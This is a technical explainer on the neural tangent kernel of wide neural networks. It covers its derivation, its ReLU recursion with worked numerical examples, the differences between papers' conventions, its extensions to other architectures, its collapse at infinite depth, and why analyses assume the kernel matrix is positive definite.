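# The neural tangent kernel: how to compute it, what it assumes and where it fails

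## What the neural tangent kernel is

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that takes two inputs to a neural network and returns the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to all its parameters. This number measures how far a small training step on one input shifts the network's prediction on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the function in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and showed that, when the network is very wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and barely changes during training. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, an older method, with a matrix that one can compute before training starts. Researchers have used this result to prove that wide networks fit their training data and to predict how fast they do so. Networks in practical use often break the assumption that the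 kernel barely changes, because their internal representations change as they learn.

### The network and its training

A feedforward network passes an input through its layers in order. Each hidden layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. Here that function is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The number of entries in a hidden layer is its width, m, and L counts the hidden layers. With one hidden layer and one output, the network is

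f(x) = √(2/m) · Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),  r = 1, …, m.

Each hidden unit r has an output weight aᵣ and a weight vector wᵣ with d entries, one for each entry of the input. Together these weights form the parameter vector θ, so a network with d = 10 and m = 1,000 hidden units has 11,000 parameters. With 100 training inputs, this network is heavily overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly.

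Training starts from random weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by √m keeps the sum from growing with the width. Using unit-variance weights and dividing each layer by the square root of its input width is called the NTK parameterisation. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) include the extra factor of 2 for ReLU to make up for the half of the signal it discards. They leave the first layer undivided, while Jacot and colleagues divide it by √d. For a ReLU network without biases, this difference only multiplies the kernel by a constant.

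The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each of length 1, with target values y₁, …, yₙ. The squared loss is ℓ(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers this loss by taking small steps against its gradient. As the steps become infinitely small, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇ℓ(θ), which is easier to analyse.

### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of some list of features of x with the same features of x′. The simplest one uses the inputs themselves as features, so k(x, x′) = x·x′. For example, two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have kernel value ½ with each other and 1 each with itself. The kernel matrix H contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. If these two inputs are the training set, its rows are (1, ½) and (½, 1).

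An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. This H stretches (1, 1) by 3/2 and (1, −1) by ½. No kernel matrix has a negative eigenvalue, because for any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, cᵀHc is the squared length of a combination of feature vectors. But if we add a third input in the same plane as the first two, the 3 by 3 matrix has an eigenvalue of 0, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent. A kernel matrix has the inverse used in the next formula only if all its eigenvalues are positive, in which case it is called positive definite.

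Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x as

f*(x) = k(x, X) H⁻¹ y,

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. Suppose the two inputs at 60 degrees have targets 1 and 0. Then H⁻¹y = (4/3, −2/3). At the first training input the kernel row is (1, ½) and the prediction is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, as it should be; at the second it is 0. An input of length 1 halfway between them has kernel value √3/2 with both, and the prediction there is about 0.58.

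### How the predictions move in training

Write u(t) for the list of the network's predictions on the n training inputs at time t. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the parameters obey

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ),

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule each prediction changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩ (uⱼ − yⱼ).

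The inner products form an n by n matrix H(t), the kernel matrix of the NTK at the current parameters, and the whole system becomes

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

The derivation, which Arora and colleagues state as a lemma, holds for any model with a differentiable output, including networks of any width or depth. The equation is exact, except that ReLU has no derivative at zero, so one has to choose a value there, and steps of finite size add an error that shrinks with the step size. The same derivation covers an input outside the training set, whose prediction changes by the sum of the training errors, each weighted by the kernel value between that input and the corresponding training input.

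The equation is exact, but that doesn't make it solvable, because H(t) depends on the parameters, which depend on all the training so far. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the kernel in three lines and explains that it is unwieldy because it sums over every parameter, changes during training and depends on the random initial weights. The equation still implies that the squared error |u − y|² falls at a rate of at least 2λ|u − y|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) at that moment. The error therefore never rises under gradient flow, but it can stall if λ falls to zero, and nothing so far rules that out.

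Freezing the kernel can give badly wrong predictions even for a network with a single hidden unit. Suppose the network is trained on one input, x = 1, with target 1, and both weights, a and w, start at 0.1. The unit stays active, so the ReLU has no effect, and without the scale factor the output is f = a·w. The gradient is (w, a), so H = a² + w², which starts at 0.02. Gradient flow keeps the two weights equal and brings both to 1, where H = 2, a hundred times its initial value. With H frozen at 0.02, the output would take about 34 units of time to reach one half, but the actual network takes about 2.3.

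Width changes the picture because no single unit has to do much. For the one-hidden-layer network above, the kernel is an average over m units,

(2/m) Σᵣ [σ(wᵣ·x) σ(wᵣ·x′) + aᵣ² (x·x′) 1ᵣ],

where 1ᵣ equals 1 if unit r is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. At the start the m terms are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average settles on a fixed value as m grows. In training, each unit has a gradient of order 1/√m and moves correspondingly little, while the small movements add up to a finite change in the output. The kernel of an actual finite network is called its empirical kernel, a term that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use for exactly this random, changing object. The limiting kernel is the fixed function to which it tends as all hidden widths grow.

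### The linearised network

There is a model for which H never moves at all. Take the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around their initial values θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This linearised network is linear in θ but still nonlinear in x. Its gradient with respect to θ is ∇f(x; θ₀) for every θ, so its kernel matrix is H(0) throughout training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes training this network as ordinary linear regression with the NTK in place of the plain inner product x·x′. The features are the entries of the gradient at θ₀, one per parameter, and the architecture and random initialisation fix them before training starts.

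With H constant, the prediction equation has the solution

u(t) = y + e^(−Ht) (u(0) − y).

The initial error splits into components along the eigenvectors of H, and the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). In the earlier example of two inputs at 60 degrees, with targets (1, 0) and predictions that start at zero, the error has equal parts along (1, 1) and (1, −1). By time 2, the first part has fallen to 5% of its initial size and the second only to 37%, so the predictions are about 0.79 and 0.16. The slowest component determines how long training takes, which is why much of the later analysis depends on λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix.

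If H is positive definite, every component dies out and the linearised network fits the training data exactly. At any other input x it ends at

f_∞(x) = k(x, X) H⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x, X) H⁻¹ u(0)].

The first term is the kernel regression predictor with the NTK as its kernel. The bracketed term comes from the random initialization. It is zero on the training inputs but generally not elsewhere, so two networks with different starting weights make the same predictions on the training data but generally differ on other inputs. The two usual ways to remove this term are to average over many random starts, since the initial output has mean zero, or to multiply the network's output by a small constant so that it starts close to zero everywhere. Arora and colleagues use the second method in their proof.

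All of this describes the linearised network, and the real network may behave differently. In the single-unit example, the linearisation reaches the target when both weights are 5.05, but the actual network would output about 25 with those weights. For squared loss and a positive λ₀, Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between the outputs of a network and its linearisation shrinks like 1/√m if the step size stays below a threshold. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models also happens close to the linear regime, so this analysis may apply to more than wide networks trained from scratch.

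### Where the idea came from

The link between wide networks and kernels is older than the NTK. In the 1990s Radford Neal, working on Bayesian methods for neural networks, proved that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, so it is completely described by its mean and the covariance between its values at pairs of inputs. Neal used the central limit theorem. The output is a sum of m independent contributions from the hidden units, each with variance of order 1/m, so it tends to a normal distribution as m grows. For the ReLU network above, the limiting output at any input of length 1 has mean 0 and variance 1. The random initial output is therefore as large as typical targets of ±1, which is why the leftover bracket matters.

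Neal showed that the limit exists without giving the covariance. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived it for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units. This made exact prediction with an infinite network possible, in computation time that grows as the cube of the number of training points. He also compared finite Bayesian networks with the infinite one on data with a single input variable. The finite networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to match it, though ten were enough for some draws. Later papers extended Neal's result to deep networks and many other architectures.

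The Gaussian process limit describes a network before training. The covariance of that process is also a kernel, and it is the correct one if gradient descent trains only the last layer and leaves the others at their random values, because the output is linear in the last layer's weights. If gradient descent trains all the layers, the hidden layers add terms to this kernel, and the result is the NTK. The two kernels generally lead to different predictions. Lee and colleagues point out that the outputs of fully trained wide networks still have a Gaussian distribution over random initializations, but that this distribution does not generally match the posterior of any Bayesian model.

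In 2018, researchers turned to the question of what happens when all layers train. Several groups, including those of Simon Du, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Difan Zou, proved that gradient descent brings the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero, although the loss is not convex in the weights. A key step in these proofs is that the weights stay close to their initial values. As Arora and colleagues observe, this implies that the kernel also stays close to its initial value, so the proofs relied on the NTK, though not by name.

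Also in 2018, Jacot and colleagues studied the kernel itself. Later sections examine their paper's three main claims.

First, as the hidden widths grow, the kernel at random initial weights converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. A layer-by-layer recursion computes this function.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel also stays constant throughout any fixed period of training. The proof sends the widths to infinity one layer after another and needs an activation function with a bounded second derivative. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold without this condition and used ReLU in their 2018 experiments. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in networks of width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. Later work has focused more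 on the drawbacks of a constant kernel than on whether it can be achieved. In this limit, the hidden representation of each input also stays constant, so the network learns no features. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that theorists should study a different infinite-width limit.

The third claim relates the convergence of training to the kernel's positive definiteness. The squared loss is convex in the predictions, though not in the weights, so training with a fixed positive definite kernel moves the predictions all the way to the targets. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere, for any network with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function of bounded slope. Their networks have biases, but the ReLU networks considered here do not, so the result does not automatically carry over.

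## Computing the kernel matrix layer by layer

The limiting kernel of a fully connected network is easy to compute without building the network. For each pair of inputs, the calculation starts from their inner product. At every hidden layer, it updates the covariance of the network's activations on the two inputs and the kernel's value for that pair.

### The covariance recursion

Write g₀(x) = x for the input. Hidden layer h then computes

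zₕ(x) = Wₕ gₕ₋₁(x),  gₕ(x) = √(2/m) σ(zₕ(x)),  h = 1, …, L,

and the output is f(x) = a·g_L(x), with the same random initial weights as before.

Hold gₕ₋₁ fixed for both inputs. Each entry of zₕ(x) is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0, and its covariance with the same entry of zₕ(x′) is gₕ₋₁(x)·gₕ₋₁(x′). For a hidden layer, that inner product is an average over m units, and it settles on its expected value as m grows. Let Σₕ(x, x′) be the limit of gₕ(x)·gₕ(x′). The covariance recursion is

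Σ₀(x, x′) = x·x′,  Σₕ(x, x′) = 2 E[σ(u)σ(v)],

where u and v are jointly normal with mean 0, variances Σₕ₋₁(x, x) and Σₕ₋₁(x′, x′), and covariance Σₕ₋₁(x, x′). A layer of any number of units thus reduces to an expectation over two numbers.

The kernel also needs the derivative covariance, which has the same u and v but the slope of the activation function in place of its value:

Σ̇ₕ(x, x′) = 2 E[σ′(u)σ′(v)].

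The slope of ReLU is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so Σ̇ₕ is twice the probability that a unit in layer h is active on both inputs.

### The kernel recursion

The NTK is a sum over all parameters, and it helps to group them by weight matrix. By backpropagation, the gradient of the output with respect to Wₕ is the outer product of two vectors: the activations gₕ₋₁(x) that enter the layer, and the gradient bₕ(x) of the output with respect to zₕ(x). The inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors,

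[gₕ₋₁(x)·gₕ₋₁(x′)] · [bₕ(x)·bₕ(x′)].

The factor on the left tends to Σₕ₋₁(x, x′). For the other factor, the chain rule gives bₕ from bₕ₊₁ by multiplying by the transpose of Wₕ₊₁, setting the entries of inactive units to zero, and scaling by √(2/m). If Wₕ₊₁ were independent of everything else in this step, the step would become multiplication by Σ̇ₕ, by the law of large numbers. Wₕ₊₁ is not independent, because the forward pass also used it and it helped determine which later units are active. Arora and colleagues show that replacing Wₕ₊₁ with a fresh random copy gives the same limit, with a rigorous proof for ReLU.

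Working down from the output therefore multiplies in one derivative covariance per layer. The output weights contribute Σ_L, since the gradient with respect to them is just g_L(x). In total,

Θ_L = Σ_L + Σ_{L−1}Σ̇_L + Σ_{L−2}Σ̇_{L−1}Σ̇_L + … + Σ₀Σ̇₁⋯Σ̇_L.

An extra hidden layer multiplies every existing term by one more derivative covariance and adds one new term. That is the kernel recursion:

Θ₀ = Σ₀,  Θₕ = Θₕ₋₁ Σ̇ₕ + Σₕ.

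The new kernel is the old kernel times the derivative covariance, Θₕ₋₁Σ̇ₕ, plus the new covariance, Σₕ. The Σₕ term comes from training the last layer and is the Gaussian process kernel of the untrained network. The Θₕ₋₁Σ̇ₕ term comes from training all the layers below. Jacot and colleagues remark that this second term does not vanish in the infinite-width limit, even though each hidden unit barely changes.

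### Closed forms for ReLU

For ReLU both expectations have exact formulas. Take u and v with variance 1 and correlation ρ = cos φ, and think of them as w·x and w·x′ for a random vector w and two unit inputs at angle φ. The unit is active on both inputs if w lies within 90 degrees of each. Projected onto the plane of the two inputs, such vectors fill a wedge of angle π − φ out of the full 2π. Twice that probability is

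κ₀(ρ) = (π − arccos ρ)/π.

The corresponding formula for the activations is

κ₁(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

κ₁ is the integral of κ₀ from −1 to ρ, because the derivative of κ₁ with respect to ρ is κ₀ and κ₁(−1) = 0. It is zero there because no unit is active on both of two opposite inputs. Arora and colleagues write both functions with arcsin ρ instead of arccos ρ, which is equivalent because arcsin ρ + arccos ρ = π/2.

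Both functions equal 1 at ρ = 1, thanks to the factor 2 in the definitions. A unit input therefore keeps length 1 through every layer, on average, and each Σₕ(x, x′) is itself a correlation. Calling it ρₕ, the whole computation for a pair of unit inputs is

ρₕ = κ₁(ρₕ₋₁),  Θₕ = Θₕ₋₁ κ₀(ρₕ₋₁) + ρₕ.

For inputs of other lengths, the kernel equals its value at the normalised inputs times |x||x′|. It helps to clip ρ to [−1, 1] in code, because rounding can push the inner product of two nearly identical inputs slightly above 1, where arccos is undefined.

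### Two inputs at 60 degrees

The two inputs from the previous section have ρ₀ = ½ and φ = π/3. For one hidden layer,

κ₀(½) = (π − π/3)/π = 0.667,
κ₁(½) = (0.866 + ½ × 2.094)/π = 0.609,
Θ₁ = ½ × 0.667 + 0.609 = 0.942.

The correlation is 1 on the diagonal, so each diagonal entry is 1 × 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel matrix has rows (2, 0.942) and (0.942, 2). Its eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 2.942 and 1.058, so λ₀ = 1.058. Training the output weights contributes 0.609 to the off-diagonal entry, and training the hidden weights contributes 0.333.

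The second hidden layer starts from ρ₁ = 0.609, an angle of about 52 degrees. At this value κ₀ = 0.708 and κ₁ = 0.684, so the off-diagonal entry becomes 0.942 × 0.708 + 0.684 = 1.351. Each diagonal entry is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and the eigenvalues are 4.351 and 1.649. With L hidden layers, each diagonal entry is L + 1, because each weight matrix, including the output weights, contributes 1.

Much of the growth in λ₀ from 1.058 to 1.649 comes from the extra weight matrix, since λ₀ only rises from 0.529 to 0.550 as a fraction of the diagonal. The predictions also change little. With targets 1 and 0, the plain inner product predicted 0.58 at the input halfway between the two training inputs. The one-hidden-layer kernel has value 1.603 between that input and each training input, so it predicts 1.603/2.942 = 0.54.

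### Why published matrices differ

These numbers will probably differ from those in a given paper. Papers follow different conventions for constants, biases, which layers to train and how to count layers, but all use the name NTK for the result.

Differences in constant factors are the least serious. For a ReLU network without biases, Jacot and colleagues' scaling (no factor 2, first layer divided by √d) divides the whole kernel by d·2^L. Kernel regression gives the same predictions because the constant cancels between k(x, X) and H⁻¹, but training takes d·2^L times as long at the same step size, and any λ₀ in a theorem shrinks by the same factor.

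Biases change the shape of the kernel. Jacot and colleagues add β² to the covariance at every layer, with β = 0.1 in their experiments. The effect depends on the length of the inputs. For two images of 784 pixels, scaled to length 1 and at an angle of 60 degrees, dividing by √784 gives each a variance of 0.0013 in the first layer. The bias adds 0.01, which raises their correlation from 0.5 to 0.94 before the first activation function.

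Some theorists train only part of the network. In *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020) keep the output weights at their initial values, which removes the final term Σ_L from the kernel and reduces the diagonal from L + 1 to L. With one hidden layer, the kernel is then ρκ₀(ρ).

Papers on neural bandits, algorithms that repeatedly choose among actions and use a network to predict the rewards, often use another variant. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) computes a matrix H̃ with the recursion above and defines the kernel matrix as H = (H̃ + Σ)/2. Since H̃ already contains Σ, H is the full last-layer term plus half of the lower-layer term. This is the kernel of a network whose output weights have half the variance assumed here. The smallest eigenvalue of H lies between half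 that of H̃ and a somewhat larger value that depends on Σ, so no single factor converts one eigenvalue to the other.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees and one hidden layer, the conventions give these matrices:

| Convention | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 2, all layers trained (Arora and colleagues) | 2 | 0.942 | 1.058 |
| Output weights fixed (Huang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
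| H = (H̃ + Σ)/2 (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.776 | 0.724 |
| No factor 2, first layer divided by √d, d = 2, no biases (Jacot and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.264 |

L is also easy to misread. Jacot et al. and Zhou et al. use it to count weight matrices, so L = 2 in their papers means a network with one hidden layer.

### Recursion or gradients

The other way to get a kernel matrix is to build a finite network, compute its gradient at every training input and take inner products. This gives the empirical kernel, which contains a random error.

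With one hidden layer, a diagonal entry is the average of m independent terms, one per hidden unit. Each term is 2(u² + a²) if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The terms have mean 2 and variance 12, so the error in the entry has a standard deviation of √(12/m), or about 0.11 with 1,000 hidden units. Reducing this to 0.01 requires 120,000 units, or an average over many smaller networks.

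For deeper networks, Arora and colleagues proved a bound for any fixed pair of inputs of length at most 1. The error is at most (L + 1)ε with probability 1 − δ if every hidden layer has a width of order (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ). Earlier results covered only the infinite limit and did not give a sufficient width. The bound looks pessimistic because it requires 16 times the width to halve the error, whereas the calculation for one hidden layer requires 4 times.

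These errors can reduce accuracy in practice. In 2019 Arora and colleagues compared exact convolutional kernels with kernels computed from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels. The task was to sort small photographs into two classes. The random kernels were four to seven percentage points less accurate than the exact ones without pooling, and up to about 42 points less accurate with it.

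The recursion also requires less computation. It needs about n²d multiplications for the inner products of the inputs, plus a few operations per pair and layer. For 10,000 inputs with d = 784 and a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units (about 2.8 million parameters), the recursion takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. Storing all the gradients would take 28 billion numbers, and their inner products would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. The factorisation in the derivation above avoids most of this storage and computation. If one stores gₕ₋₁ and bₕ for each layer instead of the full gradient, each pair of inputs takes about 7,000 multiplications instead of 2.8 million.

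When a network has several outputs, its empirical kernel is larger than the limiting kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that different outputs do not interact in the infinite-width limit, so a single n by n matrix is enough for all of them. The empirical kernel of a ten-output network has a 10 by 10 block for every pair of inputs, so it has 100 times as many entries.

Computing the kernel of a particular network requires its gradients, especially after training, because its weights are then no longer independent random draws.

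### Convolutional, residual and attention layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Because positions share weights, their activations are correlated, and one covariance per pair of images is no longer enough. Arora and colleagues keep a covariance for every pair of positions, one in each image. For images of P by Q pixels and filters of q by q, their algorithm works as follows.

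1. For every pair of positions, multiply the pixel values at matching places in the two surrounding q by q patches and add up the products.
2. At each layer, apply the ReLU formulas to every pair of positions, using the variances at those positions, and divide by q².
3. Update the kernel as before (old kernel times derivative covariance, plus new covariance), and again add up over matching places in the patches.
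4. After the last convolution, add up the entries in which both positions are the same. If the network instead averages each channel over the whole image before its output, a step called global average pooling, average over all pairs of positions.

Computing the kernel matrix takes on the order of n²P²Q²L operations for n images of P by Q pixels and a network with L layers. Two 32 by 32 images have about a million pairs of positions, each with its own entry, whereas a fully connected network has one entry per pair of images. Without pooling, only the 1,024 entries with equal positions are needed, because the filter shifts both positions by the same amount and these entries therefore depend only on each other. With pooling, all the entries are needed. Earlier researchers considered this infeasible and used random sampling, but Arora and colleagues wrote their own GPU code and computed the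 exact kernel for networks with up to 20 convolutional layers on all of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs.

Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, so the gradient can also bypass the layer. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives the recursion for this case. The recursion multiplies the previous layer's kernel by the derivative covariance plus 1, then adds the new covariance as before.

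*Depth-induced NTK* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists attention-based models among the architectures to which the kernel has been extended. Attention layers, the main component of today's language models, are harder to treat than convolutions because they combine the vectors at different positions in a text with weights that are themselves random functions of the input. All the outputs of one attention head share these weights, so in the usual scaling their randomness averages out when the number of independent heads grows, but not when a single head is widened. The recursion then needs an expectation over the softmax function, which turns scores into weights. This expectation has no closed form comparable to κ₁.

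Most uses don't require programming these rules by hand. Neural Tangents, a Python library that Roman Novak and colleagues presented in 2020, computes limiting kernels from a description of the architecture and empirical kernels from gradients. Hayou and colleagues used it to fit the kernel predictor to 10,000 images. At that size, inverting the kernel matrix takes on the order of n³ = 10¹² operations, more than computing its entries with the recursion for a fully connected network.

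### The limit of infinite depth

Nothing stops the recursion at two layers. For the inputs at 60 degrees it continues like this:

| Hidden layers | Correlation ρ_L | Off-diagonal entry | Diagonal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.810 | 2.463 | 6 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 4.108 | 11 | 0.373 |

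The correlation climbs towards 1, which means that a deep random network sends all inputs in nearly the same direction. The ratio of the off-diagonal entry to the diagonal falls, and the ReLU formulas show where it ends up. With ρ = cos φ, the rule ρₕ = κ₁(ρₕ₋₁) becomes

cos φₕ = cos φₕ₋₁ + (sin φₕ₋₁ − φₕ₋₁ cos φₕ₋₁)/π.

For small angles the bracket is about φ³/3 and the cosine about 1 − φ²/2. This gives φₕ ≈ φₕ₋₁ − φₕ₋₁²/(3π), or equivalently 1/φₕ ≈ 1/φₕ₋₁ + 1/(3π). After many layers φₕ is close to 3π/h, whatever the angle was at the start, and so

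κ₀ = 1 − φ/π ≈ 1 − 3/h.

The new covariance is close to 1, so the kernel recursion becomes Θₕ ≈ (1 − 3/h)Θₕ₋₁ + 1. If the solution grows in proportion to depth, Θₕ = ch, then the right-hand side is about ch − 4c + 1, which equals the left-hand side when c = ¼. The diagonal is h + 1, so the ratio of Θₕ to the diagonal tends to ¼ for every pair of distinct inputs.

The ratio converges slowly, and at ten layers it has covered only about half the distance from ½ to ¼. Hayou and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks exactly at the rate log(L)/L, while Huang and colleagues have an upper bound with an unspecified power of the logarithm. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) derives the limit through the same 1 − 3/h step but states a rate of 1/L. The logarithm belongs in the rate because, when the expansion is carried one term further, 1/φₕ grows like (h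 + 1.5 log h)/(3π).

### What the limit does to predictions

Divided by its diagonal, the kernel matrix of an infinitely deep network has ones on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are (n + 3)/4, for the direction in which all entries are equal, and ¾ for every other direction. The matrix is invertible and even well behaved, so the network still fits any set of targets. But a new input now has kernel value ¼ with every training input, wherever it lies, and kernel regression predicts

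(y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3)

for all of them. This is roughly the average target. In the two-input example the prediction is 0.2 everywhere except at the training inputs themselves. Huang and colleagues work this out for targets that sum to zero, with a small penalty on large coefficients added to the regression, and every new input gets exactly 0.

In 2020 they also tested how deep a kernel has to be before this shows, by running kernel regression on two-class image tasks with depths from 1 to 2,000 layers. The training error was always zero, but the test accuracy of the feedforward kernels fell with depth. With 200 training images, it was no better than guessing once the kernels had about 1,000 layers.

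Before 2025, Hayou and colleagues compared the kernel's predictions with actual training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For fully connected ReLU networks with suitable initial variances, the two accuracies were within a percentage point of each other at depths of 3 and 30. At depth 300, the kernel predictor did no better than chance, while stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, reached 98%. This is good evidence that very deep networks do not train the way their limiting kernel predicts, but weaker evidence about the cause. Small differences between kernel values near ¼ can still put the right class first, and Huang and colleagues needed far more depth to reach chance with far fewer images, so numerical precision may have contributed to the failure at depth 300.

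The initial variances matter much more in a deep network than in a shallow one. For a ReLU network without biases, the factor 2 lies on a boundary called the edge of chaos. With the smaller factor of Jacot and colleagues and a positive β, correlations approach 1 exponentially fast with depth, and the entire kernel matrix, including its diagonal, tends to one constant. That matrix is singular, so even fitting the training data becomes impossible in the limit. For other activation functions, such as tanh, large weight variances put the network in a chaotic phase, where the correlation between different inputs settles below 1. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) finds that depth makes wide networks in the chaotic phase easier to train but also makes them behave like hash functions, which give unrelated outputs for similar inputs.

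### Replies to the depth problem

One reply is to change the architecture. Huang and colleagues multiply the output of each residual block by 1/L before adding it to the block's input. The kernel of the infinitely deep network, divided by its diagonal, is then

½(κ₁(ρ) + ρκ₀(ρ)),

which still depends on the angle between the inputs. It is also exactly half of the one-hidden-layer kernel Θ₁ computed above, 0.471 at 60 degrees. So the scaling prevents the collapse, but it does so by making infinite depth equivalent to a single hidden layer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with practice, where deeper residual networks often do better. Hayou and colleagues scale the block at layer l by the milder 1/√l. The kernel still becomes trivial in the end, but the gap shrinks only like 1/log L.

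Tian and colleagues take the limit in depth instead of width. In their network, evenly spaced hidden layers feed directly into the output, and the kernel converges as the number of layers grows. They prove a positive lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue and show that the kernel stays constant in training under certain conditions, including a limit on the size of the weight matrices that keeps signals from growing between layers. In their experiments the new kernel performed about as well as the ordinary one, so there is little reason yet to prefer it for prediction.

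St-Arnaud and colleagues keep the plain feedforward network but question the order of the limits. Earlier work fixed the data and took the depth and training time to infinity, whereas St-Arnaud and colleagues let both depend on the data.

The argument for depth follows from the angle recursion, in which 1/φₕ is roughly 1/φ₀ + h/(3π). The starting angle φ₀ keeps its influence until h is comparable to 3π/φ₀, which is many layers when two inputs are very close together. St-Arnaud and colleagues give this depth as order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation of the pair after the first nonlinear layer. As a dataset grows in a fixed dimension, a new input tends to have closer neighbours among the training inputs, so the network can be deeper and still distinguish them.

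Training inputs that lie close together push the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix H towards zero, and H⁻¹ then magnifies small errors in the targets. Training for a finite time t replaces the factor 1/λ in the kernel predictor with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds t, however small λ is. Stopping well before time 1/λ₀ therefore keeps the predictions bounded. Unlike some earlier results on early stopping, the theorem does not require the data to come from a distribution with a density.

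The reply shows that the collapse is not inevitable, but the depth it permits may be small. For points spread uniformly over the sphere, the depth scale that St-Arnaud and colleagues propose grows roughly like n^(1/(d−1)). In their example of about a billion points in 128 dimensions, the scale is about 1.4, before an unspecified constant is applied. Data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface would allow more depth. Their simulations in 128 dimensions also suggest a small scale, since about 5 layers were enough to stabilise the smallest eigenvalue for large datasets. These experiments track eigenvalues and the size of the predictions, not test error, so they don't show whether the extra depth helps.

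All these results apply when the width goes to infinity before the depth does. If the two grow together, the kernel of a finite network stays random, and the recursion no longer describes it.

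## Checking that the kernel matrix is positive definite

The ReLU kernel matrices computed above for two inputs at 60 degrees all have an inverse. Some other datasets and networks give singular matrices, which most analyses of wide networks exclude by assuming that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, is above zero. For most networks, a theorem guarantees this under mild conditions on the inputs. It is harder to tell whether λ₀ is large enough to be useful, which depends mostly on how close together the inputs are.

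### Why analyses assume it

If λ₀ = 0, the kernel predictor k(x, X)H⁻¹y is undefined. Training with a fixed kernel also never shrinks the error component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

A positive smallest eigenvalue also excludes points where gradient descent gets stuck. Let J be the matrix whose n rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) at the current weights. The empirical kernel matrix is then H = JJᵀ, and the gradient of the loss is ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(u − y). If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of this H,

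|∇ℓ|² = (u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≥ λ|u − y|² = 2λℓ.

Gradient descent stops only where the gradient is zero, and the loss is also zero there if λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, is positive. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) describes the inequality behind this result as the basis of many proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

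ReLU networks can have stationary points with positive loss. If every hidden unit is inactive on a training input with target 1, the output for that input is 0 and stays at 0 under small changes to the weights. This is consistent with the inequality because the row of H for that input is all zeros, so λ = 0.

The λ in the inequality belongs to the actual network at its current weights, whereas λ₀ belongs to the limiting kernel, so a proof has to relate the two. If λ stays above λ₀/2 throughout training, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

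### Semidefinite, definite and bounded below

Every kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. It is positive definite exactly when the n gradients ∇f(xᵢ) are linearly independent, meaning that Σᵢ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ) is zero only when all the cᵢ are zero. Whether this holds depends on the inputs and the network but not on the targets.

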